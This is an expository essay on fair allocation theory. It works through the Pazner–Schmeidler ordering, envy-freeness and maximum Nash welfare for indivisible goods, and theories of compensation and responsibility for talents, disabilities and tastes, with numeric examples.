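Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that neither of the two limited kinds of information is enough for a full ordering that satisfies weak Pareto and anonymity. For two people, their proof uses four allocations of 20 apples and 20 bananas. Each allocation wastes 19 units of one fruit and gives each person half of the remaining unit.

| Allocation | Ann | Bob |
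|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12 apples | 8 apples |
| A2 | 8 apples | 12 apples |
| B1 | 12 bananas | 8 bananas |
| B2 | 8 bananas | 12 bananas |

Suppose Ann prefers 12 apples to 12 bananas but 8 bananas to 8 apples, and Bob has the opposite preferences. Suppose also that their indifference curves are the same near these bundles and differ only at bundles that no one could make from the fruit in use.

1. Both people prefer A1 to B1, and both prefer B2 to A2. By weak Pareto, A1 is better than B1 and B2 is better than A2.
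2. If Bob had the same tastes as Ann, anonymity would make A1 tie with A2, and B1 tie with B2.
3. Giving Bob Ann's tastes changes nothing that the ordering may use when it compares A1 with A2, or B1 with B2. So both ties hold with Bob's real tastes as well.
4. A1 is then better than B1, which ties with B2, which is better than A2, which ties with A1. The ranking is circular.

An ordering can avoid this if it is allowed to use people's whole indifference curves at the two allocations. The Pazner–Schmeidler ordering needs just one point on each curve, but that point may lie outside the permitted range. Suppose two allocations both leave eight of the ten apples unused, and one gives Ann two apples and eight bananas. She is indifferent between that bundle and one with four apples and four bananas, but nobody could have four apples when only two are in use. If we rank only allocations that use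 all the resources, indifference curves within the available resources are enough.

So the older explanation of fair allocation theory's success was partly right. Selecting good allocations requires less information than ranking them all, but still more than Arrow allowed.

### Are the fractions utility numbers?

Ann's fraction is higher for one bundle than for another exactly when she prefers the first, so it is a utility function in the economist's sense. For any one preference profile, the Pazner–Schmeidler ordering is maximin applied to these functions. The ordering satisfies Pareto indifference, because if everyone is indifferent between two allocations, each person's fraction is the same in both. It also satisfies weak Pareto and is welfarist within a single profile, so Kaplow and Shavell's argument doesn't apply to it.

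The ordering isn't welfarist across profiles, as V and W again show. When Bob's utility is a + 2b, the utility vectors are (20, 20) for V and (22.5, 15) for W. Changing his utility to 2b leaves both vectors the same, because he has no apples in either allocation. But the ordering ranks V first in the first case, by 0.67 to 0.50, and W first in the second, by 0.75 to 0.67. No single ordering of utility vectors can produce both rankings. In the welfarism theorem's terms, the ordering violates independence because it also depends on how Bob values bundles with apples.

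The fractions also allow a kind of comparison between people. In W, with the original utilities, Ann is better off than Bob in the sense that she finds her bundle as good as three quarters of all the fruit, while he finds his only as good as half of it. This doesn't mean she is happier.

### Equal fractions do not rule out envy

With two people, equal fractions and efficiency guarantee no-envy under the usual assumptions about preferences, but with three people they don't. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl share nine apples and nine bananas. Ann cares only about apples, so her utility from a apples and b bananas is a. Bob's is a + 2b and Carl's is a + b.

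| | Ann | Bob | Carl | Fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pazner–Schmeidler rule | 4 apples | 6 bananas | 5 apples, 3 bananas | 4/9, 4/9, 4/9 |
| Market rule | 6 apples | 6 bananas | 3 apples, 3 bananas | 6/9, 4/9, 3/9 |

Under the Pazner–Schmeidler rule, each of the three is indifferent between their own bundle and four ninths of each good, but Ann envies Carl, who has more apples than she does and some bananas too. Under the market rule, nobody envies anyone else. Both allocations are efficient.

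The two rules differ in how they treat Carl because he has no strong preference between the two fruits. Under the market rule, he gains nothing from trade and might as well keep his equal share, while Ann gains much by swapping bananas she doesn't want for apples. The Pazner–Schmeidler rule makes her share those gains with him. People who think Ann should be allowed to keep whatever she gains by fair trade will prefer the market rule.

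Choosing a different reference bundle doesn't always eliminate envy. Thomson cites an example by Andrew Postlewaite in which every efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocation contains envy. In favour of egalitarian-equivalence, Thomson notes that some versions never leave anyone worse off when there is more to divide. If the reference bundle always has the same proportions, extra resources can only raise the common level. This guarantee is hard to combine with both efficiency and no-envy.

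### Fleurbaey and Maniquet's programme

Fleurbaey and Maniquet develop these ideas into a general method. They state principles for allocating resources fairly, add the Pareto conditions, and work out which social orderings satisfy them. Besides the leximin version of the Pazner–Schmeidler ordering, they propose one based on the market rule, which converts each person's position into an amount of money at suitable prices and ranks allocations by the smallest amount. Both orderings are based on comparisons of people's indifference curves, not their utility levels.

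In his review *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Adler considers the book's project a success on its own terms but questions those terms. One of his concerns is *absolute priority*, the view that any gain to a worse-off person outweighs any loss to a better-off one.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet derive absolute priority from three principles that sound much milder. The first is that an allocation should not rank lower after a transfer of goods from a richer person to a poorer one with the same tastes, provided that nothing is lost in the transfer and the recipient remains the poorer of the two. The second is Pareto indifference. The third is a weaker version of Arrow's independence, which lets the ranking of two allocations depend only on everyone's indifference curves through their bundles in those allocations.

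Suppose Ann and Bob have the same tastes. Ann has one apple and one banana, and Bob has nine of each. A reform leaves Ann with 1.1 of each and Bob with two of each. Bob loses fourteen pieces of fruit and Ann gains a fifth of a piece, but the three principles together imply that the reform makes things no worse.

Piacquadio blames the independence condition. If the ordering can't use the indifference curves between Bob's old position and his new one, it can't take into account how much he has lost, so there is no way to balance his loss against Ann's gain. However, Fleurbaey and Maniquet also derive absolute priority without the independence condition, from a stronger transfer principle and the condition that people unaffected by a change shouldn't influence the ranking. They argue that absolute priority is less radical than it sounds because its implications depend so much on how one identifies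 the worst off, and that even free-market libertarians could accept it on some definitions.

Adler also objects that the Pazner–Schmeidler ordering depends on the total amount of each good. Suppose there are another twenty apples in a warehouse that nobody can get into. With the original utilities, Ann values the new total at 70 and Bob values it at 50. Their fractions become 0.29 and 0.40 in V, and 0.32 and 0.30 in W. W now ranks above V, although neither allocation uses the extra apples. Adler thinks a planner should first rank the allocations and then see which are possible, without letting the total affect the ranking.

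Fleurbaey presents this dependence as one way out of a three-way conflict, which he considers another way of reading Arrow's theorem. A reasonable ordering must take account of at least one of three things: utility levels beyond what preferences reveal, people's utilities at infeasible options, or which options are feasible. The Pazner–Schmeidler ordering takes account of the third. One could use a fixed reference bundle instead of the actual total, but then the ordering may depend on what people think of bundles that nobody could have. Fleurbaey and Maniquet add that an ordering that ignores the total may fail to choose equal shares even when equal shares are efficient. Adler doesn't see this as a problem, because people with different tastes may not be equally well off with equal shares.

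He would prefer a measure of well-being that respects people's preferences and allows comparisons between people. One could then give extra weight to the worse off without giving them absolute priority. But he concedes that there is no agreed method for measuring well-being this way, so his alternative is also unfinished for now.

Piacquadio tries to avoid giving the worst off absolute priority while still using only preferences. He starts with a series of larger and larger sets of bundles, and rates each person's position by the set whose best bundle they would like as much as their own. If each set contains all bundles no larger than a given fraction of a reference bundle, these ratings are Pazner–Schmeidler fractions. He then uses people's other indifference curves to convert the ratings into numbers that can be added, instead of looking only at the lowest rating. A large enough gain to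 other people can therefore outweigh a small loss to the worst off.

However, his axioms leave the choice of sets largely open. In the example with Carl, sets based on fractions of all the fruit put Ann at six ninths and Carl at three ninths under the market rule. Sets based on what a person can buy when apples and bananas cost the same would rank them equally, since each has six pieces of fruit and neither could buy a bundle they prefer for the same money. Preferences don't determine which comparison is right. Choosing one requires a judgment about what people should have equal shares of, but it doesn't require measuring how satisfied they are.

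## How maximising the product of utilities limits envy

Choosing the allocation with the largest Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, keeps envy small, even though Nash welfare depends only on utility levels. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) proved this for indivisible goods, assuming that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. The theorem is the best evidence that a rule based on utilities can limit envy.

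### Envy up to one good

No rule can guarantee no-envy when goods are indivisible, so the theorem uses a weaker criterion, *envy-freeness up to one good*. It requires that whenever person i envies person j, there is some good g in j's bundle such that

u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j without g).

Nobody actually takes g away. Imagining the bundle without it is just a way to limit how much envy is acceptable.

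In January 2016 a man who had to divide more than thirty pieces of furniture with his brothers wrote to Spliddit, a non-profit website that helps people divide things. He had tried it with three people and five goods, all worth the same to everyone, and it gave one person three goods and the others one each. This division fails the test, because someone with one good would still envy the first person after one of the three goods was removed. The sum of utilities is the same for every division, so maximising it doesn't rule this one out. If each good is worth 1, the product is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for the website's division and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 if two people get two goods each and the third gets one. Spliddit switched to maximising the product that May.

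Envy-freeness up to one good is easy to achieve on its own if people take turns picking their favourite remaining good. From her first pick onwards, each person likes what she picks at least as much as anything the others pick before her next turn. She can therefore envy someone only because of the one good they took before her first pick. But taking turns gives everyone almost the same number of goods, and two people might both gain by exchanging one good for several. No such exchange remains when the product of utilities is as large as possible and above zero, because any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody would increase the product.

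### Four chairs

Suppose Ann and Bob divide four identical chairs, each worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob.

| Ann's chairs | Bob's chairs | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (0, 12) | **12** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | (1, 9) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 6) | 8 | 2 | **12** |
| 3 | 1 | (3, 3) | 6 | **3** | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the sum of utilities gives Bob all four chairs. Maximising the minimum utility gives Ann three and Bob one, and Bob would envy Ann even if she had only two. Maximising the product of utilities gives them two each, so neither envies the other.

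The problem remains even if we put everyone on the same scale by requiring each person's values to add up to the same total. Suppose there is also a piano, worth 20 to Ann and 12 to Bob, and a third person, Carl, who values it at 24 and has no use for chairs. Each person's values now total 24. All three rules give Carl the piano and divide the chairs as before. Caragiannis and colleagues give other examples with equal totals in which maximising the sum or the minimum leaves envy that removing one good doesn't eliminate.

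### Why the product limits envy

Suppose an allocation maximises the product of utilities and everyone's utility is above zero, but i would still envy j whichever single good we removed from j's bundle. We can show that this is impossible by finding a good that would increase the product if we moved it from j to i.

1. Among the goods in j's bundle, let g be the one with the highest ratio of i's value to j's value. This ratio is at least as high as the ratio for the whole bundle. So g makes up at least as large a share of the bundle's value for i as it does for j:

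 u_i(g) / u_i(A_j) ≥ u_j(g) / u_j(A_j).

2. Since i would envy j even without g, u_i(A_j) is greater than u_i(A_i) + u_i(g). Replacing the first denominator with this smaller number makes the left side larger, so

 u_i(g) / (u_i(A_i) + u_i(g)) > u_j(g) / u_j(A_j).

3. Now give g to i. Call the left side of the last inequality e and the right side d. Person i's old utility is 1 − e times the new one, and person j's new utility is 1 − d times the old one. The product therefore changes by a factor of (1 − d)/(1 − e), which is above 1 because e is greater than d. So the original product wasn't the largest.

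(If j puts no value on some good that i wants, moving that good raises the product straight away.)

In the chair example, suppose Ann has one chair and Bob has three. If Bob gives Ann a chair, he loses a third of his utility, while half of Ann's new utility comes from that chair. The product rises by a factor of (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, from 9 to 12.

A single utility vector doesn't include cross-valuations, the values people put on each other's bundles. But finding the largest product means comparing the vectors of all possible allocations, including those in which one good has moved from one person to another. If getting one of Bob's chairs would raise Ann's utility from 1 to 2, that chair is worth 1 to her. With additive values, such comparisons are enough to work out who envies whom. The rule is still welfarist, since it ranks any two allocations by their utility vectors alone.

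The proof works only if the product of utilities is positive. If there are three people and two goods, somebody always gets nothing, so every allocation has a product of zero and maximising the product could mean giving both goods to one person. Caragiannis and colleagues deal with this by finding a largest group of people who can all have positive utility at once, maximising the product within that group, and giving nothing to anyone else. A person left out can't envy a member of the group by more than one good. If she did, that member could keep a good they value and give her another that she values, which would make the group larger.

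When people can split the goods, maximising the product of utilities removes envy completely. If each good is divided into many small pieces, any remaining envy would disappear if one piece were removed from the envied person's share. As the size of the pieces shrinks to zero, so does the envy. With additive values, this gives the same result as the equal-income market rule, where people trade from equal shares.

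The guarantee can fail when values aren't additive, for instance when a second bicycle is worth less to someone who already has one. Caragiannis and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases, which counts only what the other person's goods would *add* to one's own bundle.

### Why other functions fail

The product is one of many ways to combine utilities. An *additive welfarist rule* applies an increasing function f to each person's utility and maximises the total. If f(u) = u, the rule maximises the sum of utilities. If f is the square root, it gives priority to the worse off. If f is the logarithm, it maximises the product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) was the first paper to show that, among all these rules, only maximising the product always ensures envy-freeness up to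 one good.

Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, found that this is true even if all the goods are identical. With four chairs, only two each will do. Suppose each chair is worth a to Ann and b to Bob. Moving one from Ann to Bob must then lower the total, so

f(2a) − f(a) > f(3b) − f(2b).

This has to hold for every a and b. The square root fails when a is 1 and b is 3, because two chairs each scores 3.86, while one chair for Ann and three for the other person gets the higher score of 4.

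Larger numbers of chairs give more conditions of this kind. For every k, the gain in f from having k + 1 chairs instead of k must be greater than the gain from having k + 2 instead of k + 1, whatever a chair is worth to each person. The full version of the paper (2024) shows why this leads to the logarithm:

- For each k, consider the range of gains from k to k + 1 chairs over all possible values of a chair. The ranges for different k can't overlap, and they all lie between zero and some finite limit. Their widths therefore have a finite total.
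- Cut every chair in half. Going from k to k + 1 chairs is the same as going from 2k to 2k + 1 halves and then to 2k + 2. So the range for k is no wider than the ranges for 2k and 2k + 1 put together. Cutting again gives the same result for quarters, and so on.
- If the range for k had any width, there would be infinitely many separate groups of ranges, each at least that wide in total, and they wouldn't fit below the limit. So the range is a single point.

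Going from one chair to two must therefore increase f by the same amount whether a chair is worth 1 or 1,000. The only continuous increasing functions that do this at every k are the logarithm and versions of it multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a constant. All of these rank allocations the same way.

This is why rescaling matters. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 makes every product 10 times as large, so the product rule still chooses the same allocation, and no-envy is also unaffected. Other additive welfarist rules may choose a different one. If the goods are identical and everyone has the same total, a good is worth the same to everybody, and Celine and colleagues note that any strictly concave f (one that rises ever more slowly) succeeds. Equal totals help less when the goods differ, because a valuable good that goes to someone else, like Carl's piano, can hide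 a difference in scale between the remaining people.

*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) considers rules that maximise a continuous function of the utility vector that rises whenever somebody's utility does, even if the function isn't a sum of separate terms. It shows that, when some allocation gives everyone positive utility, such a rule can guarantee envy-freeness up to one good only if it makes the same choices as maximising the product.

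Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that no other rule of this kind can guarantee even envy-freeness up to two goods, or up to any other fixed number. To see how the envy grows, suppose Ann and Bob have 400 chairs instead of four. The square-root rule gives Ann 100 and Bob 300, so she stops envying him only if 200 chairs are removed from his share. Maximising the product still gives them 200 each.

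### Where other rules also succeed

Whether the product is unique depends on which values people may have. Celine and colleagues report the following results for additive welfarist rules, again assuming that everyone can have positive utility at once.

| Possible values | Functions f that guarantee envy-freeness up to one good |
|---|---|
| Any positive value, with identical goods | only the logarithm |
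| The same two possible values for everyone | only the logarithm |
| Equal totals, three or more people | only the logarithm |
| Equal totals, two people | the logarithm and others, such as −1/u |
| Whole numbers | the logarithm and others, such as log(u + 1) |
| Only 0 and 1 | any f that is strictly concave on whole numbers |

Requiring whole-number values helps because it rules out very small positive ones. If Ann and Bob divide four identical chairs, worth 0.01 each to Ann and 0.03 each to Bob, log(u + 1) is almost equal to u, so the rule works much like maximising the sum of utilities and gives Bob all four. With values of 1 and 3, it gives them two chairs each.

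This makes the uniqueness result less decisive in practice. Spliddit asks people to divide 1,000 points among the goods in whole numbers, so other rules would give its users the same guarantee. One of them, the *harmonic rule*, counts a utility of u as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u.

The harmonic rule can also avoid an unattractive result of maximising the product. Celine and colleagues describe a case in which, with ten people, only one allocation gives everyone something they value. It gives one person a utility of 10 and the other nine a utility of 1 each, for a total of 19. Maximising the product selects this allocation because every other one has a product of zero. The harmonic rule leaves one of the nine with nothing and raises each of the other eight to 9 or 10, for a total of 83. This allocation is also efficient and envy-free up to one good. I suspect many people would prefer it, though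 the person who gets nothing probably would not.

### How much envy one good can hide

Envy-freeness up to one good is a weak guarantee when one good is worth far more than the rest. Suppose Ann and Bob divide a desk, a car and a kettle, worth 20, 200 and 1 to Ann and 0, 11 and 1 to Bob. The product of their utilities is largest, at 240, when Ann gets the desk and Bob gets the car and the kettle. Giving Ann the car as well would reduce it to 220. Ann values her own bundle at 20 and Bob's at 201, but the allocation is still envy-free up to one good because Bob's bundle without the car is worth only 1 to her.

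A stricter criterion, *envy-freeness up to any good*, requires envy to disappear whichever good one removes. Without the kettle, Bob's bundle is still worth ten times as much to Ann as her own. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025), in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair*, show how much depends on the range of values:

- If every good has one of two values, and these are the same for everyone, maximising the product satisfies the stricter criterion.
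- If each person has their own two values, a person's bundle is worth at least two thirds of what they think another's is worth after the removal of any good.
- With three possible values, there is no such minimum fraction. The envy can be as large as in the general case.

### Judging an allocation by its product

The theorem applies to allocations X and Y because both have the largest possible product. In Y, person 1 values her own bundle at 4 and person 2's at 7. If p is removed from person 2's bundle, she values the rest at only 3, so her envy disappears. The theorem therefore limits the envy in Y, but it gives no reason to choose X over Y, even though X contains no envy.

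A larger product doesn't mean less envy, either. If person 2 gives r to person 1 in X, who has no use for it, the utilities become (4, 4, 8) and the product falls from 256 to 128. Nobody envies anybody in the new allocation, though its product is half that of Y.

If an allocation doesn't maximise the product, its utilities don't determine whether removing one good from a bundle would end another person's envy of it. Suppose person 1 has a lamp worth 3 to her and nothing to anyone else. Persons 2 and 3 have three books each and value every book at 4. Person 1 values three of the six books at 3 each and the others at nothing. If person 2 has two of the books person 1 values and person 3 has one, removing one of those two books ends person 1's envy. If person 2 has all three, person 1 still values the bundle at 6 after one book is removed, so her envy remains. In both cases the utilities are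 (3, 12, 12) and the product is 432.

An allocation's product of utilities shows that envy is small only if we know that no possible allocation has a larger product. The possible allocations must also include the transfers that the proof uses. Suppose Ann and Bob could choose only between one chair for her and three for him, or all four for her. The first option would have the larger product, 9, but Ann would still envy Bob if he had one chair fewer.

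An allocation whose product is only close to the maximum can still leave too much envy. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard in general, although Caragiannis and colleagues wrote a program that solves problems with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. According to Lin and colleagues, the best fast approximation guarantees a geometric mean of people's utilities within a factor of 1.45 of the maximum. Giving Ann one of four chairs and Bob three is within a factor of 1.16, but still leaves too much envy. Spliddit can avoid this problem because its users' points are whole numbers, so any transfer that raises the product raises it by enough for the program to detect.

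## Needs, talents and tastes behind equal utility levels

Bob can give Ann a chair she envies, but not his eyesight, quick mind or cheerful temperament, which also affect how well off people are. Disability, low talent, expensive tastes and lack of effort can all leave people at the same utility level. A rule based only on utility levels therefore has trouble distinguishing these causes, which many theories of justice treat differently.

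### Four people at the same level

Suppose Ann, Bob, Carl and Dee share 24 units of money. Each also produces output equal to their talent times their effort, and each person's utility is their money plus their output. The example follows one in Fleurbaey and Maniquet's *Compensation and Responsibility* (2006), a survey of how economists have tried to compensate people for some disadvantages while holding them responsible for others.

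| | Talent | Effort | Output | Money | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Carl | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Dee | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Bob and Carl have the same output, money and utility, but Bob has little talent and works hard, while Carl has plenty of talent and makes little effort. Someone who wants to compensate people for low talent but not for low effort will think Bob should have more than Carl, but the utility vector contains no information about talent or effort.

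The same difficulty arises when utilities are unequal. If Ann gets 7 units of money, Bob 5, Carl 9 and Dee 3, their utilities are 8, 8, 12 and 12, so the talented people are better off. If they get 7, 9, 5 and 3 instead, their utilities are 8, 12, 8 and 12, so the hard workers are better off. Both divisions leave two people at 8 and two at 12, so an impartial welfarist rule must rank the divisions equally.

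### Disability and costly tastes

In Sen's disability case, A gets half as much utility as B from any income. When 100 units of income are divided between them, maximizing total utility gives A only 20, while equalizing their utilities gives A 80.

Suppose A isn't disabled but enjoys only rare and expensive food, and so gets half as much utility as B from any income. Every division of the 100 units leads to the same two utilities as before, so a welfarist has to treat the gourmet exactly like the disabled person. In either case, A gets 80 units if we equalize utilities and 20 if we maximize their sum.

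Sen's *Weak Equity Axiom* rules out the 20 units. It requires that a person who has lower utility than another at every level of income get no less income. But it also refers only to utilities, so it protects the gourmet as much as the disabled person.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used expensive tastes in 1981 to argue that egalitarians should equalize people's resources, not their welfare. On his view, people should take responsibility for their tastes and ambitions, even those they didn't choose. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, agree with critics who say that equalizing welfare fails to hold people responsible for their choices and preferences. (Surveys also find that people often treat needs and tastes differently.)

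The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen argued instead that people are responsible only for what they genuinely choose. On this view, a gourmet who deliberately acquired expensive tastes has no claim to extra money, but one whose parents served only expensive food might. Fleurbaey and Maniquet quote Cohen as saying that society should compensate for welfare deficits "not in some way traceable to the individual's choices".

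Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, gives an example that is awkward for this view. Suppose somebody grows up in a religion that imposes heavy burdens and much guilt. They didn't choose their upbringing, but they hold their beliefs because they think the beliefs are right, so it seems odd to offer them money as though the beliefs were bad luck. The objection is less convincing for tastes that people would gladly lose.

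A defender of welfarism can reply that paying for expensive tastes encourages people to acquire them, which leaves less for everyone else. The welfarist can then refuse to pay because of the effect on utilities, without a separate principle about responsibility. This explains why we might treat tastes and disabilities differently in practice, but not why we should do so when payments don't affect people's tastes. In that case the welfarist has to accept that the gourmet, who is as badly off as the disabled person, has as good a claim. Arneson and Cohen might agree if the gourmet had no choice about the taste.

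Giving everyone equal money also has a problem, since a wheelchair user may need more of it to get around. The London Review of Books' *Freer than others* describes this as a difference in people's capacity to turn resources into worthwhile activity. Sen therefore proposed looking at what people are able to do. A cheerful disabled person may have high utility and still be unable to leave the house.

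Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005), in *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, look for a compromise between equal income and equal welfare. The rules they arrive at equalize an index that combines a person's resources and welfare. For example, if we equalize the product of income and utility, A gets about 61 units of income and B about 39, but A has lower utility. The index still doesn't distinguish the disabled person from the gourmet.

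### Dworkin's envy test

Dworkin's version of the no-envy test can distinguish them, because he counts a person's capacities among their resources. Let x be a person's money and y their health or talent. The test requires that

u_i(x_i, y_i) ≥ u_i(x_j, y_j) for all people i and j.

Each person imagines having someone else's money and capacities while keeping their own tastes. When incomes are equal, the disabled person would prefer B's income and health to their own, and so envies B. The gourmet already has the same income and health as B, so wouldn't gain from the exchange.

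Sometimes no amount of money can remove this kind of envy. Dworkin's solution was to imagine an insurance market in which people have equal money and know their own tastes, but don't yet know their talents or handicaps. Nobody envies anyone at this stage because everyone has the same options. Taxes and benefits should then follow the insurance people would have bought.

The economist John Roemer objected in 1985 that such insurance can make the disabled worse off. Suppose someone with 50 units of income is equally likely to become A or B in Sen's example. Their expected utility is highest if they have 20 units as A and 80 as B, because income is more useful to B. So they would buy insurance that pays 30 units if they are healthy and costs 30 if they are disabled. This division also maximizes the sum of utilities, so Sen's original complaint applies to it.

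Fleurbaey and Maniquet also doubt that a person born with a rare genetic disease would find much consolation in hearing that they would have accepted the risk. The person never made that choice, and someone balancing their own possible futures isn't in the same position as a society balancing the interests of different people.

### The conflict between compensation and neutrality

Suppose we want to make up for differences in talent but not in effort. There are two natural demands:

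- *Compensation*: people who make the same effort should be equally well off.
- *Neutral reward*: people with the same talent should get the same amount of money.

The second demand, which Fleurbaey and Maniquet call natural reward, prevents society from favouring either hard workers or idle people. Each person keeps what their own effort produces.

For Ann, Bob, Carl and Dee, these demands conflict. Ann and Carl both make an effort of 1, but Ann produces 1 and Carl produces 3, so compensation requires Ann to get 2 units more money than Carl. Bob and Dee both make an effort of 3, but Bob produces 3 and Dee produces 9, so Bob must get 6 more than Dee. But neutral reward gives Ann and Bob the same amount, and likewise Carl and Dee, so the two gaps would have to be equal.

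Applying no-envy to money and talent together implies both demands. Ann and Carl make the same effort, so they value any given combination of money and talent equally, and whichever of them is worse off envies the other. Ann and Bob have the same talent, so whoever has less money envies the other. Therefore, no division of the money can satisfy the test.

Bob and Carl are enough to show this. With Carl's talent, Bob would produce 9 instead of 3, so he envies Carl unless he gets at least 6 units more than Carl. With Bob's talent, Carl would produce 1 instead of 3, so he envies Bob if Bob gets over 2 units more than Carl.

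Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1983 that, if we can tax people as well as pay them, an envy-free division exists exactly when no imaginary reshuffling of talents would raise total output. Bob and Carl together produce 6 but would produce 10 if they exchanged talents, so envy is unavoidable.

If output were talent *plus* effort, both gaps would be 2 and the demands would agree. They conflict here because talent makes effort more productive. Fleurbaey and Maniquet show that, when utility is money plus some function of talent and effort, the demands are compatible in general only if that function is the sum of a talent term and an effort term. Applying no-envy to money alone would avoid the conflict, but it would give everyone 6 units without compensating anyone for low talent.

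### Weakening one of the demands

Fleurbaey and the economist Walter Bossert studied rules that satisfy one demand in full and the other in special cases. *Conditional equality* sets a reference level of effort and divides the money so that everyone would be equally well off if they all made that effort. With a reference effort of 2, the less talented would produce 2 and the more talented 6, so each of the less talented gets 4 units more than each of the more talented.

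*Egalitarian-equivalence* uses a reference talent instead. It requires everyone to be as well off as they would be with that talent, their own effort and a fixed amount of money that is the same for all. With a reference talent of 2, this amount is 6.

| | Conditional equality: money | Utility | Egalitarian-equivalence: money | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (talent 1, effort 1) | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
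| Bob (talent 1, effort 3) | 8 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Carl (talent 3, effort 1) | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Dee (talent 3, effort 3) | 4 | 13 | 3 | 12 |

Conditional equality satisfies neutral reward, but Ann ends up better off than Carl, and Dee better off than Bob. Egalitarian-equivalence gives equal utilities for equal effort, but Bob gets more money than Ann even though both have a talent of 1.

Bossert and Fleurbaey showed that these rules follow from fairly simple conditions. Conditional equality follows if money may depend only on talent and everyone must be equally well off when they all make an effort of 2. At that effort, the less talented need 8 units each and the others 4, and they must get the same amounts whatever effort they make. Egalitarian-equivalence follows if everyone must get equal money when they all have a talent of 2, and any change in talents must raise or lower everyone's utility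 by the same amount. With a talent of 2 and 6 units of money each, the four would have utilities of 8, 12, 8 and 12. Their actual talents lead to the same total output, so their utilities must stay the same.

A supporter of compensation can argue that Bob loses more from his low talent because he works hard. Conditional equality gives him only 4 units more than Dee, although their outputs differ by 6. A supporter of neutral reward can answer that Bob is responsible for how hard he works. This answer is stronger if "effort" represents a taste, such as how much a person cares about having a good singing voice. Bob then minds his poor voice more than Ann minds hers, but society need not give him more for that reason.

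Neither family of rules specifies which reference level to use, and the choice matters. Egalitarian-equivalence makes hard workers 2 points better off than the others if the reference talent is 1, and 6 points better off if it is 3. With a reference talent of 3, each of the others would also lose half a unit of money if Bob worked one unit harder. According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, if talent makes effort more productive, using the lowest talent in the population as the reference is the only way for these rules to ensure that one person's extra effort never hurts anyone else.

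Another approach is to accept that some envy will remain and try to limit it. Fleurbaey (2008), in *To Envy or To Be Envied?*, compares two ways of counting envy when both taxes and payments are possible. Giving priority to the people who envy the most others leads to compensation, because when two people make the same effort, the worse-off one envies the other and everyone the other envies. Giving priority to reducing envy of the most envied people leads to neutral reward.

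Fleurbaey prefers to measure envy by how much money it would take to remove it. If Bob gets 4 units more than Carl, each needs another 2 to stop envying the other. With any other gap, one of them needs more than 2. Both divisions in the table have this gap of 4, and nobody in either needs more than 2, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

### Envy when skills differ

In 1974 Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler found a similar problem when people have to work to produce the goods they share. If the workers' skills differ, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free, even if we judge envy only by comparing people's work and consumption.

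Suppose Ann can't bake and Dee can bake 8 loaves in a day. Ann would mind a day in the bakery as much as losing 2 loaves, and Dee would mind it as much as losing 4. Efficiency requires Dee to work all day and Ann to stay at home, because the loaves Dee bakes more than make up for her trouble. Dee then envies Ann unless she gets at least 4 loaves more than Ann does. But if Dee gets more than 2 loaves extra, Ann would rather work all day and get Dee's share.

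If Ann minded the work more than Dee did, the problem would disappear. For example, if we swapped how much each of them minds it, any gap of 2 to 4 loaves would avoid the problem.

Compensating for skill also raises the question of how much a talented person should have to work for others. Suppose Ann can bake 2 loaves in a full day and Dee can still bake 8. In 1978 Pazner and Schmeidler proposed a rule that would give each 5 loaves if both worked all day, and deduct the loaves each could have baked during any time off. Ann could stay at home and still have 3 loaves, while Dee would have to work three eighths of the day before she had any bread. Critics, including Dworkin, called this the slavery of the talented.

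Letting each keep what she bakes avoids this but does nothing about the difference in skill. Kolm suggested a compromise in which people share equally what each can earn in the first part of the day and keep the rest. How long that part should be is again a matter of judgment.

### Does equality of resources imply equality of welfare?

Dworkin's approach requires a distinction between resources, which society should equalize, and tastes, which people are responsible for. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986), Roemer argued that if resources are defined broadly enough, equalizing them is the same as equalizing welfare.

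In his example, Andrea and Bob both eat corn, but Bob gets less utility from it because his body has fewer endorphins, the chemicals that help us feel pleasure. If we call this a difference in taste, Bob has no claim to extra corn. But if we count endorphins as a resource, Bob has less of something valuable and should get more corn to make up for it.

Roemer's theorem concerns methods of dividing goods between two people. Besides treating people with identical utility functions alike, a method must satisfy these conditions, as Scanlon describes them:

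- It must work for a wide range of economies and use only the amounts of goods and people's utility functions, without knowing what the goods are.
- Its allocations must be Pareto efficient in terms of utility.
- If there is more to divide, neither person's utility may fall.
- Suppose the method has already distributed some goods, such as endorphins. It must divide the rest as it would in any economy where the remaining goods affect people's utilities in the same way, even if the first goods don't exist there.

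The only method that meets all the conditions equalizes utilities.

The third condition rules out many alternatives. Suppose Ann and Bob share ten loaves, worth 3 each to Ann and 2 each to Bob. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives Ann all ten. If they also get a jar of honey that only Bob likes, and that makes each loaf worth 4 to him, maximizing the sum gives him the honey and all the bread. Ann's utility falls from 30 to 0 although there is more to share. Equalizing utilities would instead raise each person's utility from 12 to about 17.

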